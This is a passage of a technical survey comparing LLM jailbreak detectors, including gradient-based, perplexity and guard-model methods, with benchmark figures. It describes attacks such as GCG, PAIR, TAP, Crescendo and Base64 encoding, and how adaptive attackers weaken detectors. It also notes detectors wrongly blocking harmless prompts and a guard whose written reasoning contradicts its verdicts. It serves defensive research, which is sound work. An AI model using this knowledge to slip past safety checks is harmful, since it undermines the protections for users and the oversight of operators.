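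The comparison with Llama-2 is the most interesting because GradSafe ran on the same model. When asked directly, Llama-2 did poorly: only about a quarter of the ToxicChat prompts it flagged as unsafe really were. Its gradients separated safe from unsafe prompts far better than its answers did, with no further training. GPT-4 still beat GradSafe on XSTest, and Xie and colleagues could not try their method on GPT-4 because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the model's gradients.

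GradSafe outperforms Llama Guard on ToxicChat almost entirely because of its higher recall, but it still missed a third of the unsafe prompts there. On XSTest it missed only 10 of the 200 unsafe prompts but, judging by its precision, also blocked 32 of the 250 safe ones.

Four reference prompts are very few for choosing among 2.5 million slices. The selection also inflates the unsafe prompts' similarity scores, because each prompt makes up half of the reference it is compared with. Two gradients of equal length at right angles would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average, so some slices may be selected by chance. Selecting slices still improves detection. When Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients instead, the area under the curve on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633.

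They also drew reference prompts at random from a pool of ten unsafe and ten safe ones. With two random unsafe prompts, the area on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, and with all ten it was 0.932. The headline figure of 0.936 therefore comes from a better-than-average pair, and it would be better to set up the detector with more than two unsafe prompts. The choice of safe prompts made little difference.

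GradSafe-Adapt replaces the plain average with a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns from labelled prompts how much weight to give each slice. Training it on ToxicChat's training set raised the area on ToxicChat to 0.816 and recall to 0.872, but precision fell to 0.620. With a fifth of the training data, it performed about as well as a Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. GradSafe-Adapt seems the more useful version for a service that already has some labelled traffic.

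These results don't show whether GradSafe stops optimisation-based jailbreaks. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. ToxicChat includes some jailbreak prompts, but XSTest consists of short, plain questions, and the paper doesn't test adversarial suffixes separately.

Later tests fill the gap, with mixed results. *JBShield* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, reports an F1 score of 0.98 for GradSafe on GCG prompts with Llama-2-7B, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that GradSafe let 78% of GCG prompts through with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Results on readable attacks also vary. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports detection rates on two Llama models of 96% and 97% for suffixes from AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write them, but only 43% and 8% for AutoDAN. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language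 Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that GradSafe was ineffective against an attacker who knew about the detector and targeted its score.

### Later detectors based on parameter gradients

*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents GradCoo, which keeps the reply "Sure" and the same kind of reference prompts but discards the sign of every gradient entry. Yang and colleagues argue that two prompts may strongly affect the same parameters but push them in opposite directions, and cosine similarity would count such prompts as dissimilar.

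For each component of the model, GradCoo rescales the gradient and makes every entry positive. It then multiplies the result entry by entry with an unsafe reference and, separately, with a safe one. The products sum to u for the unsafe reference and s for the safe one, and the component's score is u / (u + s). If u is 6 and s is 4, the score is 0.6. GradCoo averages these scores across components.

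With Llama-2-7B-Chat, GradCoo modestly raised the area from 0.755 to 0.789 on ToxicChat and from 0.936 to 0.955 on XSTest. Its area stayed between 0.940 and 0.960 across six affirmative replies. Yang and colleagues also report that restoring the signs cut the area on XSTest to 0.575, but this probably reflects their formula more than the value of direction, because u and s can then be negative or cancel out, which makes the ratio meaningless. GradSafe keeps the signs and works well on the same test.

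*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the locations of the largest gradients. In the five layers nearest the model's output, it marks the 200 largest gradient entries for each neuron with a 1 and sets the rest to 0. It compresses the resulting pattern by grouping similar rows, then trains a classifier to tell safe patterns from unsafe ones.

SafeQuant had a higher F1 score than GradSafe on ToxicChat (0.85 against 0.71) but a lower one on XSTest (0.85 against 0.90). Its largest lead was on WordGame, where it scored 0.80 and GradSafe scored 0.23. The attacks in WordGame replace harmful words with innocuous ones, and its safe and unsafe prompts share much of their wording.

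Much of this advantage may come from training. SafeQuant learned from hundreds of WordGame prompts built on the same template as the test prompts, while GradSafe used only a few general reference prompts. When Padakandla and colleagues picked gradient entries at random and kept their values, the classifier still scored 0.84 on WildJailbreak, a set of persuasive attacks, compared with 0.85 for the full method and 0.45 for GradSafe. Choosing the largest gradient entries therefore added almost nothing on that set.

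Chiniya and colleagues use GradSafe's cosine similarities but calculate two scores, one for the reply "Sure" and one for "Sorry", and flag a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. When a prompt is flagged, their system forces the model to begin its answer with a refusal. On XSTest, the number of safe prompts blocked fell from 32 to 15, which they report as a 52% reduction in false positives, while recall fell from 95% to 91%. On ToxicChat, their method caught more unsafe prompts than GradSafe but also blocked more safe ones.

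### Conversations and realistic harmless text

GradSafe scores one prompt at a time. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) extends it to conversations by scoring groups of consecutive user messages and giving the conversation the highest score of any group. Minghong Fang, who co-wrote the GradSafe paper, also worked on the extension. The test attacks were 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model over several messages, and the protected model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

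They measured the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, which would be 0.5 for a detector that guessed. With groups of three messages, this was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations that a language model had written, but 0.76 against 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The threshold that worked best on the artificial conversations blocked 9% of them and 91% of the real ones.

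Some of the WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates, so not every block was a mistake. The real conversations were also longer, which gives a detector that takes the highest score more chances to raise a false alarm. But neither point justifies a threshold that blocks nine conversations in ten. The artificial conversations were too easy a test because they were polished exchanges about cooking, travel and similar subjects, much like GradSafe's safe reference prompts.

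Scoring all the user's messages together detected attacks less well (0.74) than scoring each message separately (0.81). Sheta and Masoudi attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages add gradients that point away from the unsafe reference, much as ordinary words lower the perplexity of a prompt with a strange suffix. Even when messages were scored separately, a threshold that blocked 10% of the real conversations caught only 51% of the attacks.

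The detector did even worse on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and gradually narrows the subject. On 149 successful attacks, scoring single messages was no better than guessing, and scoring groups of three gave 0.31, meaning the attacks usually scored lower than real harmless conversations. The user's messages were neutral and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the model's answers, which the detector does not check. Real users sometimes write about distressing or sensitive subjects, which can raise their scores.

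Sheta and Masoudi tried to fix the detector by subtracting the effect of the earlier messages, by removing directions common in harmless conversations, and by building the unsafe reference from multi-message attacks. All three changes did worse than the unmodified detector, although they tested the last on only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations.

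## Sensitivity of the model's refusal to small changes

GradSafe compares the direction of a gradient with a stored example from known unsafe prompts. *Gradient Cuff*, a 2024 paper by Hu, Chen and Ho, describes a detector of the same name that needs no examples of attacks. It measures how easily small random changes to a prompt make the protected model start refusing. A jailbreak prompt works against the model's safety training, so small changes may be enough to make the model refuse. The model would have no reason to refuse a request for a cake recipe, so small changes should make no difference.

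### Step 1: counting refusals

A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho define the refusal loss as the probability that the protected model does not refuse a given prompt. The name is a little confusing, because the refusal loss is high when the model complies. To estimate it, the detector has the model answer the prompt N times and calculates:

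refusal loss = 1 − (number of refusals / N)

If the result is below 0.5, meaning that most of the answers were refusals, the detector blocks the prompt.

Step 1 therefore blocks only prompts that the model would refuse more than half the time. It is still useful against an attacker who keeps trying, because a prompt that succeeds one time in three will soon get through to an undefended model, but a majority vote over ten answers will usually stop it.

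The detector recognises refusals with a keyword test for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". If a user asks for help with a letter of apology, most answers will probably contain "I'm sorry", and step 1 would wrongly block the request. A refusal in German would count as compliance. Hu, Chen and Ho acknowledge that no list of phrases can cover every case.

### Step 2: shifting the prompt

Prompts that pass step 1 go on to a second test, which uses their embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token and uses in all its later calculations. In the two models that Hu, Chen and Ho studied most, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, each list has 4,096 entries. The detector draws a random list u of the same length, multiplies it by a small number μ, and adds the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt. The words stay the same, but the model receives slightly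 different numbers for them. The detector then collects another N answers, recalculates the refusal loss, and works out the slope:

slope = (refusal loss after the shift − refusal loss before it) / μ

The main experiments use a μ of 0.02 and an N of 10. The first two rows of this table show invented prompts that pass step 1, and the third shows one that does not:

| Prompt | Refusals in 10 answers | Refusal loss | After a shift | Slope |
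|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −15 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Plain harmful request | 9 | 0.1 | – | – |

One shift could miss the directions in which the model is sensitive, so the detector repeats the procedure for P random directions and combines the slopes into an estimate of the gradient:

gradient = (slope₁ × u₁ + slope₂ × u₂ + …) / P

The paper prints this formula without dividing by P, but its reported values fit an average. The detector blocks the prompt if the gradient's norm (its length) exceeds a threshold. It has to estimate the gradient by trial because the keyword test returns only yes or no, so the refusal loss has no smooth formula to differentiate.

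A random list of 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, and ten such lists are nearly at right angles to one another, so a slope of −15 in all ten directions would give a norm of about 300. The steepest possible slope is −50, which occurs when the model always answers a prompt before the shift and always refuses it after. That slope in all ten directions would give a norm of about 1,010. The median norm for GCG prompts on Llama-2 was 1,013, so at least half of these attacks stopped working altogether whichever way the detector shifted them.

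*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) shows the same contrast on Vicuna by plotting the average refusal loss around 100 harmless prompts and 100 GCG prompts. The loss is flat and close to 1 around the harmless prompts, but around the GCG prompts it peaks at the original prompt and falls quickly on all sides. This makes sense for GCG, which tunes a suffix to the exact numbers the model receives. It is less obvious that a persuasive story in ordinary English would be as fragile.

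The method collects N answers for the original prompt and N for each of P shifts, so it needs up to N × (P + 1) model queries, or 110 when N and P are both ten. In that case it needs only ten if step 1 blocks the prompt, and running queries in batches reduces the delay. For a given number of queries, trying more shifts works better than collecting more answers for each. When Hu, Chen and Ho went from 10 queries to 40, average detection rose by 13.7 percentage points if they added shifts and by 2.6 if they added answers.

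### Setting the threshold

The operator chooses an acceptable benign refusal rate, for example 5%, and runs the detector on harmless prompts. At that rate, the detector may block 50 out of 1,000 prompts. If step 1 blocks 12, step 2 may block another 38. The program sorts the remaining prompts by gradient norm and sets the threshold at the 39th largest, which leaves 38 above it.

The operator directly controls the number of mistakes, as with Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter, at least on prompts like those in the collection. Hu, Chen and Ho took their collection from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and removed toxic prompts, very short ones and ones that were not instructions. They set aside 100 prompts for testing and used the rest to choose the threshold.

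The resulting thresholds were 429 for Llama-2 and 131 for Vicuna, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit every model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports a later test of Gradient Cuff with a fixed threshold of 100, which does not control the benign refusal rate in this way.

Vicuna's threshold is also low enough that random variation can push a prompt over it. A norm of 131 corresponds to a typical change in refusal loss of about 0.13, or little more than one extra refusal in ten answers. If Vicuna refuses a prompt 10% of the time however the detector shifts it, the true slope is zero, but with only ten answers per estimate, random variation alone would produce a norm of around 135. Step 2 therefore probably works partly as a stricter version of step 1 on Vicuna, catching prompts that the model refuses occasionally as well as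 those whose refusal is sensitive to small shifts. That may help to catch attacks, but it would also catch harmless prompts that the model sometimes refuses by mistake.

### Results on six attacks

Hu, Chen and Ho built attacks from 100 AdvBench requests with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. They added translations of the requests and versions in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The table compares Gradient Cuff, with a target benign refusal rate of 5%, and Llama Guard 2, a later version of Meta's safety classifier. All figures are percentages:

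| Attack | Llama-2: Gradient Cuff | Llama-2: Llama Guard | Vicuna: Gradient Cuff | Vicuna: Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 73.0 |
| AutoDAN | 84.2 | 96.0 | 49.2 | 83.0 |
| PAIR | 77.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| TAP | 95.0 | 94.0 | 57.0 | 88.0 |
| Base64 | 80.2 | 4.0 | 100.0 | 49.0 |
| Translation | 94.6 | 98.0 | 81.1 | 97.5 |
| Average detection | 88.3 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
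| Benign refusal | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

On average, Gradient Cuff detected considerably more attacks than Llama Guard on Llama-2 and slightly fewer on Vicuna. Its lead on Llama-2 comes entirely from Base64 attacks. Without them, Gradient Cuff averages 89.9% and Llama Guard 90.4%. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff falls well behind without Base64, at 69.2% against 82.9%. Gradient Cuff was better at catching gibberish and encoded text, and Llama Guard was usually as good or better on attacks in readable language.

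Gradient Cuff still caught many more of the readable attacks than a perplexity filter did. On Vicuna, it stopped 49.2% of AutoDAN prompts, while the perplexity filter in the same experiment stopped only 1.4%, although the filter stopped every GCG prompt. The translation results are less impressive than they look because the languages tested were German, French, Swedish and Chinese, which are all much more common on the web than the Bengali or Swahili in MultiJail.

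These detection rates are higher than the detector's own contribution. They count an attack as detected if either step blocks it or if the model then refuses it unprompted, and Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks with no detector at all. Removing step 2 shows how much of the work it does:

| Version | Llama-2: detection | Llama-2: benign refusal | Vicuna: detection | Vicuna: benign refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
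| Step 1 only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both steps, 1% target | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Both steps, 5% target | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

On Vicuna, step 1 alone adds only about six percentage points to what the model refuses by itself, and step 2 adds another 45 points at the 5% target. Step 2 matters less on Llama-2, which already refuses most of these attacks because of its stronger safety training.

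The keyword test probably overcounts harmful answers, but it probably doesn't overstate the detector's benefit. Gradient Cuff cut the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 76.7% to 25.7% by the keyword test and from 46.4% to 13.0% when GPT-4 judged the answers, a slightly larger relative reduction.

The benign refusal rates are much less certain than the detection rates. The test set had only 100 harmless prompts, so each blocked prompt adds one percentage point, and the fractional percentages in the table come from averaging five runs. Three blocks in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%. The difference between 3.4% and 4.0% on Vicuna therefore doesn't show which detector blocks fewer harmless prompts.

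The rate seems to be higher for other kinds of text, judging by results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. With Gradient Cuff, Llama-2 answered 37.8% of the questions correctly and Vicuna 46.2%. With a perplexity filter instead, they scored 41.1% and 48.7%. Neither detector changes the prompts it lets through, so the gap must come mainly from blocked questions. If the blocked questions were of average difficulty, Gradient Cuff blocked at least 8% of the questions on Llama-2 and 5% on Vicuna, compared with 2.2% and 3.4% of the chatbot prompts.

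### Attackers who know about the detector

A fairer test of a detector lets the attacker respond to it. Hu, Chen and Ho adapted GCG, PAIR and TAP to target a model behind Gradient Cuff and measured detection again, with the same 5% target:

| Attack | Llama-2: original | Llama-2: adapted | Vicuna: original | Vicuna: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
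| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |

The adapted GCG attack used full knowledge of the detector and access to the model's internals, yet detection hardly changed. Its suffixes had smaller gradient norms, but the median on Vicuna fell only from 876 to 636, still almost five times the threshold.

PAIR halved detection on Vicuna without any access to the model's internals, which is more worrying because an outsider could attempt it against a commercial service. PAIR can change the whole framing of a request, and some framings may make the model so likely to comply that a small shift doesn't bring the refusal back. Gradient Cuff would then have trouble distinguishing the prompt from a harmless one. It is unclear why TAP, which works in a similar way, gained almost nothing on Vicuna. With about 100 prompts per attack, small differences could be due to chance, but the 34-point drop under PAIR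 is too large for that.

### Weakening tokens instead of blocking prompts

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) uses gradients to find the tokens in a prompt that do most to make the model comply, then weakens those tokens before the model answers. The method doesn't block prompts itself. If it works, the model recognises the weakened prompt as harmful and refuses it.

The method has four steps:

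1. The program calculates the affirmation loss, which is the negative log probability that the model would reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."
2. It calculates the gradient of this loss for each token's embedding. The norm of that gradient is the token's influence.
3. It marks the most influential quarter of the tokens.
4. It multiplies the embeddings of the marked tokens by a number β between 0 and 1, and the model answers the altered prompt.

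In a model with only two numbers per token, a token with the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (3, 4) has an influence of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If that puts it in the top quarter and β is 0.3, its embedding becomes (0.6, −0.3). The direction stays the same, so some of the token's meaning should survive. A β of 0 would reduce the embedding to zero. Hu, Chen and Ho wanted to avoid this because earlier work had found that deleting tokens makes answers to harmless prompts much worse.

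Like GradSafe, Token Highlighter starts from the loss on an affirmative reply, but it computes the gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings instead of the model's parameters, and it uses only the gradient's size. The probability of a fixed reply changes smoothly with the embeddings, so Token Highlighter can compute this gradient exactly. This takes one extra forward and backward pass through the model, whereas Gradient Cuff may need 110 queries.

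The method has no threshold and alters every prompt, including harmless ones. It therefore has no detection rate, so Hu, Chen and Ho report attack success and answer quality instead. They tested it against GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, a human-written role-play prompt called AIM, and an attack that puts a long series of fake conversations before the request. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 compare the protected model's answers to AlpacaEval instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the protected model's answer.

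On Vicuna, Token Highlighter cut average attack success from 73.0% to 14.2%, but it also lowered the win rate from 77.2% to 69.8%. On Llama-2, attack success fell from 11.5% to 1.8% and the win rate from 76.3% to 74.7%. Weakening randomly chosen tokens on Vicuna instead left attack success at 55.0%, so the gradients identify tokens that matter to the attack. Changing the wording of the affirmative reply made almost no difference.

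The extended version, which Hu, Chen and Ho posted in 2024, breaks down the results on Vicuna by attack. The Gradient Cuff figures come from a cheaper setup with 50 queries:

| Attack | No defence | Token Highlighter | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87% | 14% | 19% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 1% | 50% |
| PAIR | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| TAP | 63% | 38% | 39% |
| Fake conversations | 66% | 0% | 28% |
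| AIM | 85% | 5% | 83% |
| Average | 73.0% | 14.2% | 40.8% |

The text of both versions gives Gradient Cuff's average as 24.3%, but the results for the six attacks average 40.8%, so Token Highlighter's lead was larger than the text suggests. The two methods performed about equally against PAIR and TAP, and neither did very well. Gradient Cuff barely reduced AIM's success, which suggests that small random shifts rarely disturb Vicuna's compliance with this role-play prompt. Token Highlighter makes a much larger change to selected tokens, which was enough to stop the attack.

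The results depend heavily on how much larger the change is. Hu, Chen and Ho used a β of 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama-2. On Vicuna, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 increased average attack success from 14.2% to 46.3%. At 0.5, the win rate was the same as with no defence, but 59.7% of attacks succeeded. Marking half of the tokens at a β of 0.3 reduced attack success to 8.0% and the win rate to 58.8%. A setting that works on one model may therefore stop few attacks on another, or spoil too many of its ordinary answers.

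The win rate doesn't measure how often the weakened prompts lead the model to refuse a harmless request. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened often on several sets of harmless prompts, and attribute it to the method marking harmless tokens as dangerous. This is a natural risk of marking a fixed share of every prompt, because the method marks the most influential quarter of the tokens even in a harmless question, such as one about apple juice.

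Token Highlighter remained fairly effective when Hu, Chen and Ho adapted attacks to it. Attack success on Vicuna rose by about ten percentage points for GCG and four for TAP, and by two points or less on Llama-2. They did not test an adapted version of PAIR, the attack that had weakened Gradient Cuff most.

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) propose a reason why weakening tokens works. When a model produces an answer, it gives each token in the prompt a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token contributes. They found that the harmful part of a prompt receives less attention as an attack becomes more successful. In GCG attacks on Google's Gemma-2-9B, median attention to that part fell from about 80% to about 30% of its level without a suffix. Token Highlighter partly reversed this shift, and stronger settings restored more attention and stopped more attacks.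 This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because weakening the suffix could stop attacks in another way and raise attention to the request only as a side effect.

The marked tokens can also help a person see how an attack works. In examples from Vicuna, the marked tokens in GCG prompts were all in the suffix, and those in TAP prompts were in parts of the role-play and in instructions to begin by agreeing. In harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, they were mostly question words, "please" and punctuation. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* offers the method for this purpose. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies the same influence score to retrieved documents to find false answers that an attacker has planted.

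## Semantic analysis of what a prompt asks for

Semantic detectors examine the request itself, whereas perplexity filters and gradient-based detectors look for side effects of an attack in its wording or in the protected model's response to it. Someone who wants help with a fraud has to ask for it somehow, and the harm is the same whether the request comes with a gibberish suffix, inside a role-play story or in plain English. A detector that recognises the request should therefore catch attacks in styles that are new to it.

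A semantic detector also needs only the text of the prompt. A company can use one to screen prompts for a commercial model that hides its gradients, or for a model with weak safety training, which gives GradSafe and Gradient Cuff a weaker signal.

Semantic analysis depends on the harmful aim being visible in the text and on the detector being able to recognize it. ActorAttack spreads the aim over several innocuous questions, so it may not be visible in any one of them. A detector may also fail to recognize the aim of a prompt written in Bengali or in code. Someone also has to decide which requests count as harmful.

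### Guard models that label prompts

The most common design is a guard model, a language model that developers fine-tune to label text as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the model an instruction with four parts: a numbered list of harmful categories with definitions, whether to assess the user's message or the chatbot's answer, the conversation, and the reply format. The first token of the reply is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories the text violates. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the detector's score.

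User messages and chatbot answers need to be assessed separately. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The answer falls under criminal planning even though the question is safe.

The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. For training data, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a collection that Anthropic had published, had a Llama model write replies, and asked Meta's in-house experts to label both. They used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled examples for training. About half of the prompts were safe. Among the rest, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 suicide or self-harm.

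A guard model could memorise these categories and ignore the list in its instructions. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues randomly left out categories that an example didn't violate. In other copies of the example, they removed all the categories it violated and changed the label to "safe". A request for help with a burglary would become a safe example once criminal planning was removed from the list. They wanted the model to apply whatever policy it was given, so that a service with different rules could edit the list without retraining the model.

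Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, found that Llama Guard 2 and other open guard models recognised harm fairly well in direct requests but much less well in jailbreak prompts. They built a training set of 86,759 items that includes both. A model trained on jailbreak prompts may learn to block anything that looks like one, such as a harmless role-play. To prevent this, they collected jailbreak tactics from real chatbot logs and applied two to seven of them to harmful and harmless requests alike. The set contains 15,778 harmful prompts of this kind and 15,750 harmless ones, so an attack-like style gives almost no indication of whether a prompt is harmful.

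They also added harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, like a question about how to "kill" a computer process. When they used WildGuard to moderate a chat system, the success rate of jailbreak attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. WildGuard can label answers as well as prompts, so part of this drop may come from labeling answers.

### Attack style, intent and written reasoning

Prompt Guard, another Meta model, has 86 million parameters, about one-eightieth as many as Llama Guard. It looks for the style of an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and doesn't assess whether the subject is harmful, so it is a borderline case of a semantic detector.

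Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that Prompt Guard 2 had an F1 score of 8.5% on AEGIS2.0, a labelled set of safe and unsafe prompts, and 41% on WildGuard's test set. Llama Guard 3 scored about 77% on both. Both sets test whether a detector can recognise harmful prompts, which Prompt Guard wasn't built to do. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 human-written jailbreak prompts but none of the 315 Bengali prompts, which were plainly worded harmful requests.

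SelfDefend uses a language model to check the prompt. In one version, the model is asked which part of the prompt breaks the rules, and in the other, what the user intends. The prompt goes through if the model replies "No". In Zhang and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, asking about intent let through fewer jailbreak prompts, an average of 30% against 44%, and blocked fewer harmless ones. The gap was widest for DrAttack, at 15% against 58%. DrAttack splits a request into innocuous phrases, so there may be no single harmful part to identify, but the intent behind the whole prompt is still recognisable.

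GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which it learned to do from reasoning written by GPT-4o. An ordinary guard model has to reach its verdict while computing a single token, but GuardReasoner can use the sentences it has already written to work out the next step. This could help with an indirect prompt, where the model first has to work out what the user wants.

Islam and colleagues argue that this kind of training teaches the guard to justify one conclusion instead of comparing two, because the teacher model often receives the correct label along with the prompt and only has to explain it. Their own guard, ARBITER, writes the most plausible innocent reading of the prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and then compares the two to decide between them. They had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model write the training examples without seeing the labels,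 then fine-tuned the same model on them.

ARBITER also has an unusual training loss. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over every token in the target text. If an example has 88 tokens of reasoning and one for the label, the label has only about 1% of the influence, although it is what decides whether the detector blocks the prompt. Islam and colleagues average the loss within each part of the text and then add the parts:

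total loss = 0.1 × reasoning + 0.5 × preliminary verdict + 1 × label + 1 × evidence + 0.1 × formatting + 0.2 × alignment

When ARBITER judges a prompt unsafe, it cites words from the prompt as evidence. The alignment term favours comparisons whose internal representation resembles that of the correct reading. With these weights, the label counts ten times as much as all the reasoning, however long it is.

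When trained on WildGuard's data, ARBITER reached an F1 of 89.1% on WildGuard's test set, practically tied with GuardReasoner (89.0%) and WildGuard itself (88.9%). When trained on AEGIS2.0, ARBITER scored 84.2% on WildGuard's test prompts, while the best rival trained on the same data scored 83.4%. On XSTest, it caught 97% of the unsafe prompts and blocked 4.8% of the safe ones.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from considering both readings. When Islam and colleagues trained on AEGIS2.0 with the ordinary loss, two-sided reasoning lowered F1 on that set from 83.9% to 77.8%. With the new loss, two-sided reasoning reached 87.1% and simpler reasoning reached 86.8%. They didn't test the new loss on a guard without reasoning, so the loss may account for most of the improvement.

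ARBITER's written reasoning also does not always match its verdict. Two people checked 200 examples and found that the comparison disagreed with the final label in about 15% of them. The reasoning could therefore mislead someone trying to find out why ARBITER blocked a prompt.

Writing out its reasoning makes ARBITER about ten times slower than a guard that gives only a verdict. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a faster successor, LR-Guard. It replaces the written reasoning with 32 learned placeholder tokens, eight for each reading and 16 for the comparison, and processes them all in one pass. LR-Guard was 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER on single prompts, with similar accuracy. A separate component can write out the reasoning on request, but only after the verdict, so it doesn't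 affect the result.

### Comparing prompts with known attacks

Many jailbreak prompts are variations on older ones. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a detector that compares each new prompt with a collection of known attacks. It finds the three stored jailbreak prompts closest in meaning and scores the resemblance, which can reveal a reworded copy of an old attack. If the score is too low to block the prompt, a second step compares it with summaries of attack strategies that the system has extracted from research papers and technical reports. This step may recognise a new prompt that uses a known trick.

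The collection can grow without retraining. When a separate detector finds that an answer is harmful, the system stores the prompt that produced it. When the collection started empty, the detection rate for prompts rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks.

The improvement depended on how similar an attack's prompts are to one another. A few examples were enough for AutoDAN and fixed role-play templates, because their prompts repeat essentially the same instructions in different words. PAIR and TAP rewrite each prompt much more freely, so earlier examples helped less. When Chang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms to make attacks less similar to the stored ones, more prompts got past the first step, but the second step compensated.

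Resemblance to an attack doesn't prove harmful intent, and a harmless role-play can look a lot like a role-play jailbreak. In a test on 1,000 harmless prompts, a tenth of which involved role-play, GuardrailAgent blocked 1.6% of the prompts. Chang and colleagues attribute most of these mistakes to overcautious matching.

### Grading malice and harmlessness separately

Zhang and colleagues' detector, SelfGrader, requires no fine-tuning and by default uses the protected model as the grader. It gives the model one instruction to rate how malicious the prompt is and another to rate how harmless it is. Both include sample questions with scores to show what different points on the scale mean.

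The detector doesn't wait for the model to write a number. It looks at the probabilities of the possible numbers as the first token of the reply, keeps the most likely fifth of them, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and takes the average:

score = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 9 × p₉

Here p₀ to p₉ are the rescaled probabilities of the digits. Suppose the model gives 2 a probability of 0.55 and 9 a probability of 0.45. Taking the most likely digit would give a score of 2, which looks safe. The average is 5.15, which also reflects the substantial probability of a 9. The average is the same every time, whereas a digit sampled from these probabilities would sometimes be 2 and sometimes 9.

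SelfGrader then turns the harmlessness score around and averages it with the malice score:

combined score = ½ × malice + ½ × (9 − harmlessness)

The threshold is the midpoint of the scale, 4.5:

| Malice | Harmlessness | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7 | Block |
| 5 | 8 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3 | Allow |

The malice score alone would have blocked the second prompt. It might be a question about a medicine that mentions an overdose, which sounds somewhat dangerous but is clearly harmless when the model evaluates harmlessness directly.

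The main experiments used a finer scale of 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and averaged the results over six sets of attacks and four sets of harmless prompts:

| Version | Pass rate | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Without the harmlessness score | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Without the malice score | 48.5% | 0.2% |
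| Without sample questions | 70.3% | 0.7% |

The detector blocks too many harmless prompts if it uses only the malice rating, and lets too many harmful ones through if it uses only the harmlessness rating. The model may tend to give high numbers whatever it is rating, which would explain both results. If it adds two points to both ratings, the malice half of the formula rises by one and the harmlessness half falls by one, so the error cancels out. Combining the ratings also makes the detector harder to fool with a suffix that pushes every answer towards zero, because this moves the combined score only to the middle of the scale. Zhang and colleagues searched for suffixes that favour the answer "0", and none of the resulting prompts got through.

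The sample questions matter even more than the second score. Without them, the model has no shared standard for what a score of 30 or 70 means, and most harmful prompts score below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough suitable examples, the difference between a prompt's score and its correct score has an upper limit:

maximum error = label error + scale mismatch + (Q − 1) × (ε + model error)

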